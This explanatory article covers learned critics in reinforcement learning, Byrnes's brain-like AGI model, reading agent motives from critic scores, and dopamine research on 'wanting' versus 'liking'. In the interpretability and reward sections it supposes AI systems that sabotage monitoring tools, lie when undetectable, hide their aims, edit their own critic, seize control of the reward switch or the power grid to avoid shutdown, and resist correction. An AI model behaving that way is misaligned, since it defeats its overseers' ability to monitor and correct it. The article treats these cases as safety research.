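# Reading what an AI agent wants from its learned value estimates

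## What is a learned critic, and how does it come to value things?

A critic is the part of a reinforcement learning system that learns to estimate how good a situation, an action or a plan is. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards and punishments. Many game-playing programs contain a critic, and some researchers expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, will contain one too, in a design that resembles the human brain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has suggested that people could read the outputs of such a critic to find out what an agent is motivated by, even when the rest of the agent is too large and complex to understand. Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so his suggestion is extrapolated from what people can study now, chiefly the critics in present-day AI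 and the brains of animals.

### Reward and value

A reinforcement-learning agent receives a number, called the reward, after each action. Programmers write the rule that determines the reward. Evolution supplied the equivalent in animals, so eating when hungry brings reward and injury brings punishment. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, lists two more elements, a value function and an optional model of the environment.

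Unlike reward, which concerns what is desirable now, value concerns what is desirable in the long run. The two differ when the payoff arrives late. The Go-playing program AlphaGo received +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of each game and nothing before that, so the reward gave no guidance forty moves in. A value function fills this gap by scoring the current position with an estimate of how the game will turn out. A value function that an agent learns alongside its policy is usually called a critic. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls the policy the actor and the value function the critic, and describes the agent as updating both as it goes.

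The exact definition of the value of a state s is

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the reward on the step after that, and so on. E is the average over everything that might happen if the agent starts in s and follows its policy. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes on the next step, 9 one step later and 8.1 one step after that.

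An agent could estimate this sum by waiting to see how everything turns out. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Barto introduced in the 1980s, avoids the wait. If the estimates were already right, the value of a state would equal, on average, the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. So after every step the agent compares the two and moves its estimate part of the way:

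V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The agent has just moved from state s to state s′ and received reward r. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and the quantity in square brackets is the prediction error.

Suppose a robot rolls along a corridor, through a doorway and onto a charger, where it receives a reward of 10 and the run ends. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, with every value starting at zero.

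| Run | Error on leaving the corridor | New corridor value | Error on leaving the doorway | New doorway value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| After many | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

On the second run, for instance, the robot gets no reward for moving from the corridor to the doorway, but the doorway now has a value of 5. The error is therefore 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the corridor's value rises by half of that. The corridor never yields a reward, yet its value eventually reaches 9 because value spreads back from the charger by one state per run. Once the estimates settle, the error is zero and learning stops, even though the robot still collects its reward.

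Most modern critics use a neural network instead of a table like this. The network takes in a description of the state and outputs an estimate of its value, and each update adjusts the network's weights. Raising the value of one state therefore also raises the value of states that the network represents similarly.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

The prediction error has a well-known counterpart in the brain. In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague published recordings of neurons in the monkey midbrain that release the chemical messenger dopamine. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55 to 80% of the recorded dopamine neurons fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward. Their firing didn't change after a fully expected reward, and it fell when an expected reward failed to come. The robot's errors follow the same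 pattern. The error at the charger is +10 on the first run, 0 after many runs, and −10 if someone has unplugged the charger.

Other laboratories have since found the same pattern in other species and tasks, and with other recording methods. Steinberg and colleagues also found causal evidence. Rats normally learn little about a new cue if an older cue already predicts the reward, because the reward is not surprising. But when the researchers used light to stimulate rats' dopamine neurons in that situation, the rats did learn about the new cue.

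The link between dopamine and prediction error is standard neuroscience, but some findings don't fit the textbook version. Dopamine in one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, ramps up as an animal nears a reward that it fully expects, and dopamine also supports some learning that involves no reward. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field will either improve the temporal-difference account significantly or abandon it. In one rival family of models, the brain works backwards from a reward to whatever came before it. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) defends a model of this sort against an experiment that had seemed to favour prediction errors, and *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) uses the same model, in which the learning rate grows with the time between rewards. These disputes are relevant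 to how closely a brain resembles an AI system with a critic, but they don't change what we know about the critic itself, because programmers write its update rule.

### Scoring imagined outcomes

The robot above had to travel the corridor to learn anything about it. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent can evaluate an action before taking it. Its world model, a learned part that represents how things are, predicts what would follow from the action, and the critic scores the predicted result. Suppose the robot stands at a fork, with the doorway to the left (value 10) and a store cupboard to the right (value 2). Neither move brings an immediate reward, so left scores 0.9 × 10 = 9 and right scores 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the robot can turn left without having tried either.

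The model learns from what it observes, and the critic learns from reward. Byrnes (2023), in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, illustrates this with a ball. A child who expects a ball to bounce and sees it stay on the ground corrects a belief about the ball. A child who drops the ball on their foot and gets hurt comes to see doing that as a bad idea. Byrnes thinks the brain does model-based reinforcement learning in the loose sense that a model informs decisions and reward shapes them. He does not think it runs any published algorithm, and in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) he calls its method a variation that nobody has yet invented.

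### Byrnes's picture of the brain

Byrnes's account of the brain's critic starts by dividing the brain into two parts, in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (2026). The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and the striatum and makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume, produces useless outputs at first and becomes useful only through experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, comes largely ready-made from the genes. It runs innate reactions, such as goosebumps in the cold, and supplies the rewards that train everything else. But genes cannot attach an innate reaction to a learned concept, because they cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to stand for debt or soy sauce. In an essay for *Asterisk*, Adam Marblestone gives the example of a researcher who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired colleague.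 The shame depends on innate circuitry, but nothing in that circuitry stands for "scientist".

Byrnes proposes that a large set of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, bridges the gap. He supposes that a human brain has hundreds or thousands of them. Each one takes in activity from the world model and learns to predict one innate signal, such as a sweet taste, the release of the stress hormone cortisol, or crying. One predicts valence, a signal for whether the current thought is worth keeping, and corresponds to the textbook critic.

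The parts work in a loop. The Thought Generator, roughly the cortex, produces a thought, which for Byrnes can be a perception, a memory, a plan or anything else the world model can represent. In textbook terms, the Thought Generator is the actor and the world model combined. The Thought Assessors turn the thought into a list of predictions. The Steering Subsystem combines that list with its own information about pain, hunger and so on, and assigns the thought a valence. If the valence is positive, the thought stays, grows stronger and may move the muscles. If it is negative, the thought disappears and the Thought Generator produces another, partly at random. For example, if someone thinks of going to the gym and then of going to the café instead, the second thought survives only if it gets a higher valence than the first.

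Valence in this sense is a property of thoughts, not of the activities they are about. The thought of going to the gym to keep a New Year's resolution may have positive valence, while the thought of the same trip to a loud, cold, smelly gym has negative valence. Byrnes treats pleasure as a separate signal from valence.

Several findings fit Byrnes's picture, but none came from a test of that picture against its rivals. Experiments on mice support the idea that innate circuits in the hypothalamus drive mating and the search for company. Marblestone also points to a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That is roughly what one would expect if evolved, species-specific instructions were located there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron serving separate compartments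 of a learning centre, an arrangement that looks somewhat like a small set of Thought Assessors.

Researchers disagree about whether the cortex learns from scratch. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes judges that computational neuroscientists such as Randall O'Reilly would probably accept most of this claim, and that evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker would reject it. The Thought Assessors, their location in and around the striatum, and the way the Steering Subsystem combines them are Byrnes's hypotheses. Marblestone is sympathetic to them, but in *Asterisk* he describes them as not yet fully worked out, either as biology or as an algorithm. He adds that the theory offers little insight into AI safety if large language models turn out to be enough for AGI.

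### Deferring to the guess and overriding it

Byrnes distinguishes two kinds of valence. The Thought Assessor outputs the valence guess, which is a learned estimate. The Steering Subsystem then sends back the actual valence, which determines whether the thought is kept or dropped. The two are often equal because the innate circuits have no evidence of their own and pass the guess along, which Byrnes calls "defer-to-predictor mode". In "override mode", the innate circuits replace the guess with a value they compute themselves.

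His example is a person who feels cold and thinks of a sweater upstairs. The walk takes thirty seconds and brings no warmth, so only the guess, passed along unchanged, keeps the person going. Once the sweater is on, signals of warmth and softness reach the brainstem, and an override supplies a positive valence regardless of the guess.

The guess learns from the actual valence that follows a fraction of a second later. One can write the rule in the same form as the temporal-difference update:

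guess ← guess + α[target − guess]

In Byrnes's rule, the target is the override value if an override occurs and the next guess otherwise. The textbook rule instead adds the reward to the next estimate. A textbook critic therefore estimates the discounted total of all future rewards, while Byrnes's estimates the value of the next override, whenever it comes. The difference hardly matters in Go, where a single result arrives at the end, but it matters more for a stubbed toe. People do not come to regard forty seconds of pain as twice as bad as twenty, which Byrnes takes as a sign that brains are closer to switching between the two values than to adding them. He expects the truth to be messier than either rule, with the Steering Subsystem often blending the guess with its own calculation.

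A wrong guess can last a long time under this rule. If the thought and the surroundings stay the same and no override arrives, the target equals the guess, so the error is zero and nothing changes. Byrnes uses the same mechanism, in a predictor of fear, to explain a story the psychiatrist David Burns tells about his schooldays. Burns, who was afraid of heights, stood in terror on top of a 12-foot ladder for about 15 minutes. Then the fear vanished within moments and did not come back. Byrnes thinks an innate circuit finally overrode the fear, and the resulting error retrained the predictor. This is a single anecdote, and other explanations would also fit it.

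### From a bite of cake to a plan

When an error does arrive, something has to determine which concepts gain or lose value from it. This is credit assignment, and Byrnes's first approximation is that whatever thought is active at the moment gets the credit. Ordinary error-correcting learning produces this result by default. Suppose that the critic computes its score by multiplying the activity x of each concept by a learned weight w and adding up the products. If the prediction error is δ, the standard learning method, gradient descent, changes the weight of concept i by

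Δwᵢ = α δ xᵢ

An inactive concept has x = 0, so its weight does not change. A strongly active concept gets a large share of the change, even if it had nothing to do with the reward. Similarly, someone who wins a prize may come to feel better about hard work, or about the underwear they happened to be wearing. This approximation has exceptions, which involve timing and whether another concept already predicts the outcome.

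Byrnes illustrates the process with a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake of sponge, cream and marzipan. As the first forkful approaches, his world model represents something like "myself eating prinsesstårta", and his Thought Assessors predict a mild treat. He would have said the cake was going to be delicious, but that belief was in his world model, and the Thought Assessors had not learned it. When he bites, taste signals travel both to the cortex and to the brainstem, where innate circuits respond with salivation, a change in heart rate and a strongly positive valence. This valence overrides the Thought Assessors' prediction and raises the learned value of the concept. If the prediction was 2 and the override is 10, then with α = 0.5 and the concept fully active at x = 1, the concept's weight rises by 4.

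Two years later, he thinks of the cake again. The concept is active, so the valence guess is positive. The innate circuits don't change the guess, so it takes effect and the thought stays. A thought about how to get some cake then scores a little higher and replaces the first one. A firm decision scores higher still, and he soon calls a bakery.

The robot's critic needed a separate run for each step that value moved backwards. People can learn to plan a holiday a month ahead, which is roughly ten million steps at three steps a second, without taking ten million holidays. Byrnes's explanation is that concepts stay active over many steps. "Getting cake" is active during the phone call and still active at the bite, so an update at the bite also changes the score of the phone call.

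Byrnes concedes that he has no rigorous model of why a firm plan should score higher than a daydream. An earlier version of his account relied on how strongly each thought activates the concept. Eli Tyre, a reader, objected that vividly imagining a mouthful of cake probably activates it far more than looking up a cash machine on the way to buy the ingredients, although the second thought is more likely to lead to cake. Byrnes replied that some signal in the cortex must distinguish viable plans from fantasies, since people can tell them apart, and that the Thought Assessors learn early in life to use it. Idle thoughts of a thing often come just before plans to get it, and firm plans often come just before getting it. He has since rewritten the passage but leaves open what the signal is, so this remains the least secure step in his account.

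The other Thought Assessors can still affect the actual valence. Suppose he feels sick on the day he plans to order the cake for the following week. One assessor predicts that the phone call will probably lead to eating, the Steering Subsystem combines that prediction with the nausea, and the actual valence falls below the guess. Ordering a large cake now feels faintly disgusting. He may order it anyway if the guess is strong enough, or if he thinks of himself as a person with foresight, since that is a different thought with different scores. The valence guess alone would not reflect his disgust, because it still rates the cake as highly as before.

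## Why look for an agent's wants in its critic?

In Byrnes's picture, a thought persists only if its valence is positive, and that valence usually comes from the critic's guess. A high guess therefore suggests that the agent is inclined to keep the thought and act on it. To infer motives, an observer would record the critic's guesses for many thoughts and look for what the thoughts with high guesses have in common. If thoughts of reporting a result honestly get high guesses, and otherwise similar thoughts of misreporting it get low ones, the agent is probably averse to misreporting.

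Byrnes (2021) set out an early version of the idea in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*. The critic in an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent produces one overall score, which he argued reveals almost nothing about the agent. Suppose engineers discover that their AGI is thinking about how to manage its own thinking. This may be a harmless attempt to work more efficiently, or it may be part of a plan to sabotage their monitoring tools. The score would be high either way, since the AGI would not be having the thought unless it had scored higher than the alternatives. Byrnes proposed giving the critic a separate head for each source of reward, so that people could see where a high score came from. Readers pointed him to similar earlier work, including OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2 and had extra prediction heads used mostly for diagnosis.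 By August 2021 he had come to believe that the brain already does more or less what he had proposed.

### Goals made of concepts

Byrnes argues that an agent can only want things that its world model represents. Someone who likes football has a concept of football that has gained value. Nobody can like or plan to bring about a pattern of sounds or shapes they have never conceived of, although they might enjoy it if they came across it. A reader objected that a cat lover surely already likes a breed they have yet to meet. Byrnes suggested asking a stranger whether she already thought her boyfriend was cute a year before they met. He expects she would say no.

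If Byrnes is right, a complete list of the valued concepts in an agent's world model would come close to a list of its wants. But the critic scores thoughts, and a thought describes a situation in only one of many possible ways. Byrnes imagines people choosing between sets of plates as prizes. Some people would take five lovely plates plus ten ugly ones over the five lovely plates alone, since the extras are free. They might also take five ordinary plates over the bigger set, because the average quality is higher. For the same reason, they would take the five lovely plates over the five ordinary ones, so their preferences would be circular. Byrnes knows of no experiment with exactly these options, but if people do choose this way, an observer who saw only one of the comparisons would get the wrong idea of what they like. He expects AGIs to have circular preferences too, and to resolve them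 when they notice them, as people tend to.

### Present values and future reward

A brain-like agent accepts or rejects a plan largely on the score that its critic gives to the predicted consequences. That score depends only on what the critic has learned so far, not on the reward the agent would actually receive. The agent may even know from its world model that the score doesn't match the coming reward, but that knowledge doesn't correct the score.

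Byrnes gives the example of cocaine, which he has never taken. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, yet the thought of taking it leaves him more or less unmoved. He explains that credit assignment responds strongly to intense first-hand experience, but weakly to hearsay or to papers on how the drug binds to dopamine transporters. That would explain why people become addicted to cocaine by using it and not by reading about it. This difference between users and readers is stronger evidence than Byrnes's own reaction, which is one person's introspection and could also come from attraction and aversion cancelling out.

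In a hypothetical case, an agent's world model correctly predicts that pressing a lever would bring a reward of 100, but the agent has never pressed it, and its critic scores the thought of doing so at 0. Making tea scores 3, so the agent makes tea. An observer who relied on the reward function would wrongly predict that the agent would press the lever, while one who read the critic would correctly predict tea. Then the agent presses the lever by accident. With a learning rate of 0.5, the lever's score rises to 50, and the agent goes for the lever from then on. Both the reward function and a new reading of the critic now give the right prediction, but the old reading still points to tea.

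This argument depends on the agent's design. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, predicts rewards as part of its model and adds them to the score of each plan. An agent built that way would press the lever as soon as its model predicted the reward of 100. Byrnes is betting that brains, and AGIs modelled on them, work differently.

His claim still allows the agent to take account of things it hasn't experienced. One reader of his work gave the example of a powerful new enemy in a video game. The player has never lost to this enemy, but the world model predicts that it would prevent a win, and winning has value, so plans to avoid the enemy score well. The reader applied the same reasoning to people who want to change an AGI's reward function. The AGI might not care that the change would bring it less reward, but it would resist if it foresaw that the change would stop it from pursuing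 the things it values now. Byrnes agreed that an AGI with goals about the future would want to take control of any switch that could make such a change.

Even a desire for reward itself has to arise through credit assignment. In Byrnes's account, people want to feel good because credit assignment has given value to their concept of feeling good, as it has to many other concepts. An AGI might likewise come to want its own reward signal a little, a great deal, or not at all, even if the reward function were the same in each case. The difference matters because an AGI that wanted the signal badly enough might seize the power grid to stop people from switching it off.

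### What the other places leave out

People judge each other's motives mostly from behaviour, which is also the easiest thing to observe in an AI, but different motives can lead to the same action. An agent that dislikes lying and an agent that dislikes getting caught will both give honest answers when someone can check them. Punishing detected lies doesn't separate the two, and Byrnes expects it to produce more skilful liars. Their critics should, however, assign different values to the thought of a lie that nobody would discover.

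Programmers would have the full reward function, since they would have written most of it, but it would leave out most of what the agent had come to want. Byrnes describes someone who always watches football and thinks of himself as a fan, without realising that he became one because it helped him fit in with his friends. A list of his innate drives would include something like a desire for approval, but nobody could infer his interest in football from that list without knowing his history.

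An agent's own statements have a different weakness, because speaking is an action like any other. If an agent wanted to hide its aims, its critic would assign a low value to the thought of admitting them. Even sincere reports can be mistaken. Byrnes imagines a hunger striker who attributes the desire to eat to an innate urge and the desire for freedom to reason. He thinks both desires come from innate drives, and that the difference the striker feels between them needs a separate explanation.

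An agent has less control over its critic than over what it says. Byrnes once cried when his boss yelled at him, although he very much did not want to, because his Thought Assessors, the part of the brain that assesses thoughts, had judged that crying was appropriate. He takes this as a sign that the part that produces thoughts can't directly control the assessors. He can still influence them indirectly, for example by picturing kittens shivering in the rain to make himself cry. An AGI might have much more control if it could access its own code and change the critic's settings.

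The remaining place to look is the world model, which contains far more than the other three and is much harder to read. Byrnes asks readers to imagine one with 10 million unlabelled nodes and a billion connections of the form "node 1984357 implies node 9238572 with strength 0.16209". That connection might mean that a certain brand of tyre often comes with a certain style of hubcap, but nothing in the data would show this. A plan would be a list of a few thousand such nodes. A person consults and edits their world model perhaps five times a second, and an AGI running at human speed would presumably do the same. Translating all of it would still not reveal the agent's motives, because a world model represents how things are, and agents with different motives, such as a doctor and a poisoner, may know the same facts about arsenic.

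### Ersatz interpretability

Interpretability research tries to understand what goes on inside trained AI models. Byrnes reserves the full sense of "interpretability" for the ability to look at any part of a learned model and understand what it is doing and why. He calls what a critic offers "ersatz interpretability", meaning an inferior imitation. It answers a fixed set of questions chosen in advance, such as whether the current thought involves eating, or at least things that have gone along with eating in the past.

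The Steering Subsystem already relies on answers of this kind, because it doesn't understand algebra or tax law. Byrnes originally argued that people could never take over its job, because they would have to grade thoughts they could not decipher. He compared this to judging the chess of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, from a dump of the connections in his brain. A reader replied that Carlsen's own Steering Subsystem doesn't understand his chess either. Byrnes accepted this and revised the passage in March 2026. He now allows that a person might grade a scorecard of things people care about, such as honesty, but he sees no benefit in using a person when a program could do it faster.

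Byrnes has suggested adding 30,000 heads, one for each word in the dictionary, each estimating whether the current thought relates to that word. Programmers would use the outputs for testing and monitoring, and the agent would not use them. Byrnes hopes, but doesn't know, that the heads would add only about 1% to the cost of running the system. However, no head would cover a concept that the AGI had invented, and the score for "dog" would be much the same whether the plan was to feed a dog or to poison it.

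It is also unclear whether people should believe a head's answers, such as that a plan almost certainly won't break any human norms. Byrnes thinks this is essentially the problem of inner alignment, which is whether an agent's learned values match the reward function that was supposed to shape them. People reading the critic therefore can't assume that the two match. He also worries that the critic may offer only a "small, foggy, and distorted window" into the world model. He thinks people will most likely never be able to prove anything about an AGI's motives, because ideas like honesty are fuzzy and the world model that represents them keeps changing.

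His warnings about interpretability in general have grown sharper. In January 2026, Byrnes, in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), added a section against treating it as a complete solution. He thinks people might be able to understand any given entry in a world model with enough time, although he doubts this for things like the thousands of unspoken habits that make a salesperson persuasive. But there will be millions of entries, and each may take careful study. He also expects that the AGI will keep learning, so people will have to keep pausing it to study it again, while a more careless company runs 100,000 AGIs at full speed. He accepts interpretability as one part of a plan.

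Reading an agent's critic avoids some of the difficulty of reading its world model, which is huge, unlabelled and always changing. The critic produces few scores, and the agent computes them anyway, so a program can log them without pausing anything. But working out what the critic is scoring highly still requires identifying a concept in the world model.

### Would a brain-like system be easier to read?

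A commenter on one of Byrnes's posts thought he was too pessimistic about this. The commenter granted that a brain-like world model would be hard to understand, but argued that it should be easier to understand than one mixed in with a policy network. A policy network maps situations directly to actions, and each of its neurons may help represent many unrelated things. If the world model were a separate part, the commenter added, people could use it as a simulator. They could run the agent's policy inside it, include some tempting opportunities to misbehave, and discard the policy if the simulated results looked suspicious.

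Byrnes asked how anyone would recognise a suspicious result. The simulation would produce another list of unlabelled nodes, and someone would still have to work out whether it meant 200 million deaths. He likened the comparison to choosing between asteroids 100 km and 150 km across. He would pick the smaller one, but either would kill everyone. His 2026 revision makes the same point about language models and calls the comparison a red herring, because the obstacles he lists would remain even if brain-like systems proved easier to read.

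The commenter is right, though, that a modular design lets people locate an agent's values, and Byrnes makes a similar point elsewhere. If people write the learning algorithm themselves, they know which part is the world model and which is the critic, even if they cannot read what either has learned. If they instead let a simulated evolution design the whole system, they would be lucky to find the critic at all.

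### Writing values in

People could also use the link between concepts and scores to change what an agent wants, by choosing a concept and raising its value. Byrnes described a way to do this in 2023, which he called a "plan for mediocre alignment". He introduces it with the example of a person who hears from someone they hugely admire that the moon is wonderful. This person might spend more time gazing at the moon, start collecting moon-themed trading cards, and strongly object to a villain's plan to blow it up. Changing the value of that one concept changes the score of every thought that includes it.

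With an AGI, the programmers would wait until it had learned enough from human language to have a concept of human flourishing. They would look for the pattern of activity that represents this concept, perhaps by noting what becomes active when someone in a video says "human flourishing", and then check that they had found the right one. They would then set the concept's value very high and possibly set the value of everything else to zero. In a critic that adds up weighted concepts, that could mean giving this concept a weight of 100 and all the others a weight of 0. The critic would then score each plan by how strongly the plan activated that concept.

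An all-knowing agent could manage with those settings, because it could work out that it needs to recharge its battery to promote human flourishing. A real agent would probably need to assign some value to recharging. Byrnes therefore suggests letting the old values fade gradually while the agent learns new ones that serve the new goal.

Byrnes thinks such an agent wouldn't cheat by making itself believe that humans were flourishing, because it would judge that plan by its current values, and a false belief wouldn't help anyone flourish. In the same way, someone who loves the moon wouldn't be satisfied with a paper circle taped to the ceiling. If agents judge plans by their current values, then their critics are worth reading, and the agents would also tend to protect a value inserted into them.

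Byrnes does not know what the agent would do. Its concept of human flourishing would be a loose bundle of associations, and it might, for example, prevent people from changing into anything that no longer fitted that concept. He considered using "being helpful" as the target instead, but to find that concept the programmers would have to catch the AGI being sincerely helpful. It might be acting helpful for other reasons, so the plan would still have the weakness of judging motives by behaviour. He called the plan mediocre because he had no strong reason to think it would either work or fail.

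Seth Herd, a colleague of Byrnes, is more hopeful about the plan. He considers it one of the two most promising he has found and knows of no compelling argument that it would fail. It uses the AGI's own understanding to define the goal, so nobody has to write out a definition of human flourishing. It should also cost little extra, which makes developers more likely to adopt it. They would have to pause training when the system understands people fairly well but cannot yet escape their control. Herd thinks this is achievable because deep networks learn at a fairly predictable pace. But he describes the result as an initial, loose alignment, does not know whether it would last in a system that keeps learning and modifying itself, and still puts the chance of catastrophe at roughly 50%.

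Byrnes also worries about whether the plan would last. *My AGI safety research* (December 2025) lists his main concerns, which he describes as very provisional. The plan seems to him to clash with continuous learning, because the programmers insert the value once, while the agent keeps forming new concepts and meeting situations that the old ones don't fit. It would also create a motivation system unlike that of any agent that has ever existed, which unnerves him, and the whole thing feels to him like a "hacky mess". He feels the same way about his main alternative, a reward function modelled on human social instincts, and he thinks both approaches have severe problems that may or may not be solvable.

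### Language models and what may follow them

All of this concerns a kind of AI that nobody has built. Today's leading systems are language models, which learn mainly by predicting text and are then trained further with reinforcement learning. They have kept improving through 2026. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes guessed that they would level off before reaching AGI as he defines it, but conceded that they hadn't yet. In June 2026 he said he regretted using the word "plateau", pointing out that chess programs get stronger every year but still won't take over the world. He thinks language models may keep improving at some things but will always be bad at others that matter, and that a different, more brain-like kind of system will eventually supply what they lack. He estimates that this is 5 to 25 years away, but says it could be more or less.

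Byrnes has never published a full case for this view. Further progress in language models is weaker evidence against its new form than against the earlier version, which predicted a plateau. Several people who discussed it with him think language models could reach AGI fairly smoothly, given enough reinforcement learning on varied tasks. Byrnes's more diplomatic argument is that nobody knows yet what form AGI will take, so some safety researchers should prepare for the possibility that fewer people are working on.

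The readout doesn't depend on his forecast. Byrnes notes that ersatz interpretability is possible with any agent that has an actor and a critic, whether or not it resembles a brain. But the critic has to be present when the agent makes decisions. Developers sometimes train a language model with a critic but normally release the model without it.

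## Does the critic's score measure wanting, liking or something else?

People usually want the things they enjoy, but experiments on rats and mice suggest that wanting and enjoying can occur separately. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has spent much of his career distinguishing the brain processes that make an animal pursue a reward from those that make it enjoy one. A high score from a critic may therefore not indicate both, so anyone interpreting the score needs to know which of the two it tracks.

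### Three parts of reward

Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, divide reward into "liking", "wanting" and learning. "Liking" is the brain's immediate pleasure reaction to a reward. "Wanting", which they also call incentive salience, is a pull towards a reward or things the animal associates with it. Learning covers the associations that let the animal predict the reward. The quotation marks distinguish "liking" and "wanting" from conscious pleasure and desire. Someone who sincerely intends to give up a drug may still feel the pull of "wanting" it. A happy face shown too briefly to notice can produce a measurable "liking" reaction without any feeling of pleasure.

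To judge whether a rat enjoys a taste, researchers film its face. Human babies lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one on the day they are born, and apes, monkeys, rats and mice do much the same. In the usual test, a thin tube puts a solution straight into the rat's mouth, and an observer watches the film in slow motion. Tongue movements and paw licks count as "liking", and gapes and chin rubs as "disliking". The rat does nothing to get the taste, so the result doesn't depend on how hard the rat would work for it. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, note that the reactions also change with hunger and learned preferences, so they don't depend on sweetness alone.

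Researchers measure "wanting" by how much an animal eats, how hard it works for a reward and what it approaches. A cue can also attract an animal that has learned to associate it with a reward. For example, some crack cocaine users scrabble after white granules that they know are not cocaine.

Berridge and his colleagues distinguish "wanting" from learning by citing how rats behave when a lever slides out of the wall shortly before food arrives. Some rats run to the lever and nibble it, while others run to the food tray. The lever predicts the food equally well for all of them, so prediction alone can't explain the difference. A textbook critic would presumably give the lever's appearance the same value in both groups, because the same food follows, so its score wouldn't show which rats had come to "want" the lever.

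### "Liking" without "wanting"

In the 1980s the dominant theory was that dopamine produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024) recounts that its authors believed this until experiments on rats' reactions to taste began to change their minds. In one of the later experiments, reported in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with a poison that destroys dopamine neurons and gave 10 others a harmless injection. Rats that lose nearly all their dopamine can still walk, chew and swallow, but they will starve next to food unless someone feeds them through a tube.

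Berridge and Robinson wanted to know whether "liking" survives when "wanting" has gone, so they reported results only for the 12 rats that refused all food throughout the tests. Eight of the 12 had lost more than 98% of the dopamine in the neostriatum, the larger part of the striatum. Three of those eight had also lost about 99% in the nucleus accumbens, a smaller part closely linked to reward. Yet the 12 rats made as many pleased reactions to sugar as healthy rats did, and more when the sugar was stronger. They also reacted normally to bitter quinine.

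However, the brainstem can produce these expressions by itself, so the rest of the brain might have stopped enjoying sugar without any outward sign. To test this, the researchers gave eight of the rats a pleasant new taste and then an injection that made them ill. After three such pairings, these rats reacted to the taste with disgust, as healthy rats did. Rats can't learn this kind of aversion without the forebrain, so it must still have been influencing their facial expressions. The result also shows that rats can learn a new dislike with very little dopamine, which is a problem for any theory in which dopamine trains all of an animal's values. But the experiment did not test whether they could learn a new "like", and the most depleted group contained only three rats.

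### "Wanting" without "liking"

Mice with extra dopamine show the opposite pattern. Peciña and colleagues, in *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003), compared 12 normal mice with 12 that had a mutation raising the dopamine level between neurons by 70%. The mice learned to run along an alley to a piece of sweet breakfast cereal. The mutants learned in fewer trials and paused about once per trial, compared with 15 times for the normal mice, although they were no faster while running. But the mutants showed no more signs of pleasure than the normal mice when given sugar solutions, and they showed fewer with the sweetest solution.

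Pleasure seems to depend more on opioids, the brain's own morphine-like chemicals, acting in a few small "hotspots". One hotspot occupies about a cubic millimetre of a rat's nucleus accumbens, less than a tenth of the structure. Berridge and colleagues report that an opioid drug injected there doubles or triples the rat's pleased reactions to sugar and doubles how much it eats. Almost everywhere else in the nucleus accumbens, the same drug increases eating by as much but doesn't increase "liking". *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) reports another hotspot in a region near the base of the forebrain.

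Rats can even be made to pursue something that hurts them. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* (2020), Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge made neurons in part of the rats' amygdala sensitive to light, so that a laser could activate them. The laser came on whenever a rat went within 2 cm of a metal rod that gave electric shocks. Control rats, whose neurons didn't respond to the laser, touched the rod once or twice and then kept away from it. The other rats averaged five shocks in the first 20-minute session, seven in the second and eight in the third. They flinched just as the controls did, but soon went back. By the third day they spent about 80 seconds of the session chewing the rod.

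When the researchers put a large block in the way, all five rats they tested climbed over it to reach the rod. Rats also poked their noses into a hole to hear a sound that had accompanied the shocks, more than three times as often as they did for a sound from their home cage.

The rats showed no such attraction to a wooden block or a dummy rod that came with the same laser but gave no shocks, which is evidence against the idea that they simply enjoyed the laser. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment and also let the rats switch the laser on for themselves. About 40% didn't, yet those rats took nearly as many shocks from the rod as the rest. Activating only the neurons with one type of dopamine receptor, called D1, was enough to produce the attraction. These rats took about 14 shocks per session, while the controls took fewer than two. According to Emotion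 Researcher's *Valence*, damage to the same part of the amygdala leaves rats' pleased reactions to salt unchanged, which fits the idea that this area matters more for "wanting" than for "liking".

When Nguyen and Berridge turned the laser off, the D1 rats' contacts with the rod fell by more than 85%. When they turned it back on, the attraction returned. So most of the attraction probably depended on what the amygdala was doing at the time, rather than on a value the rats had learned and stored. Someone who read only the rats' learned values with the laser off could easily have missed it. Amygdala activity alone wouldn't have been a reliable guide either. Warlow and colleagues found that the same stimulation made rats more fearful in a different set-up, where they couldn't escape the shocks.

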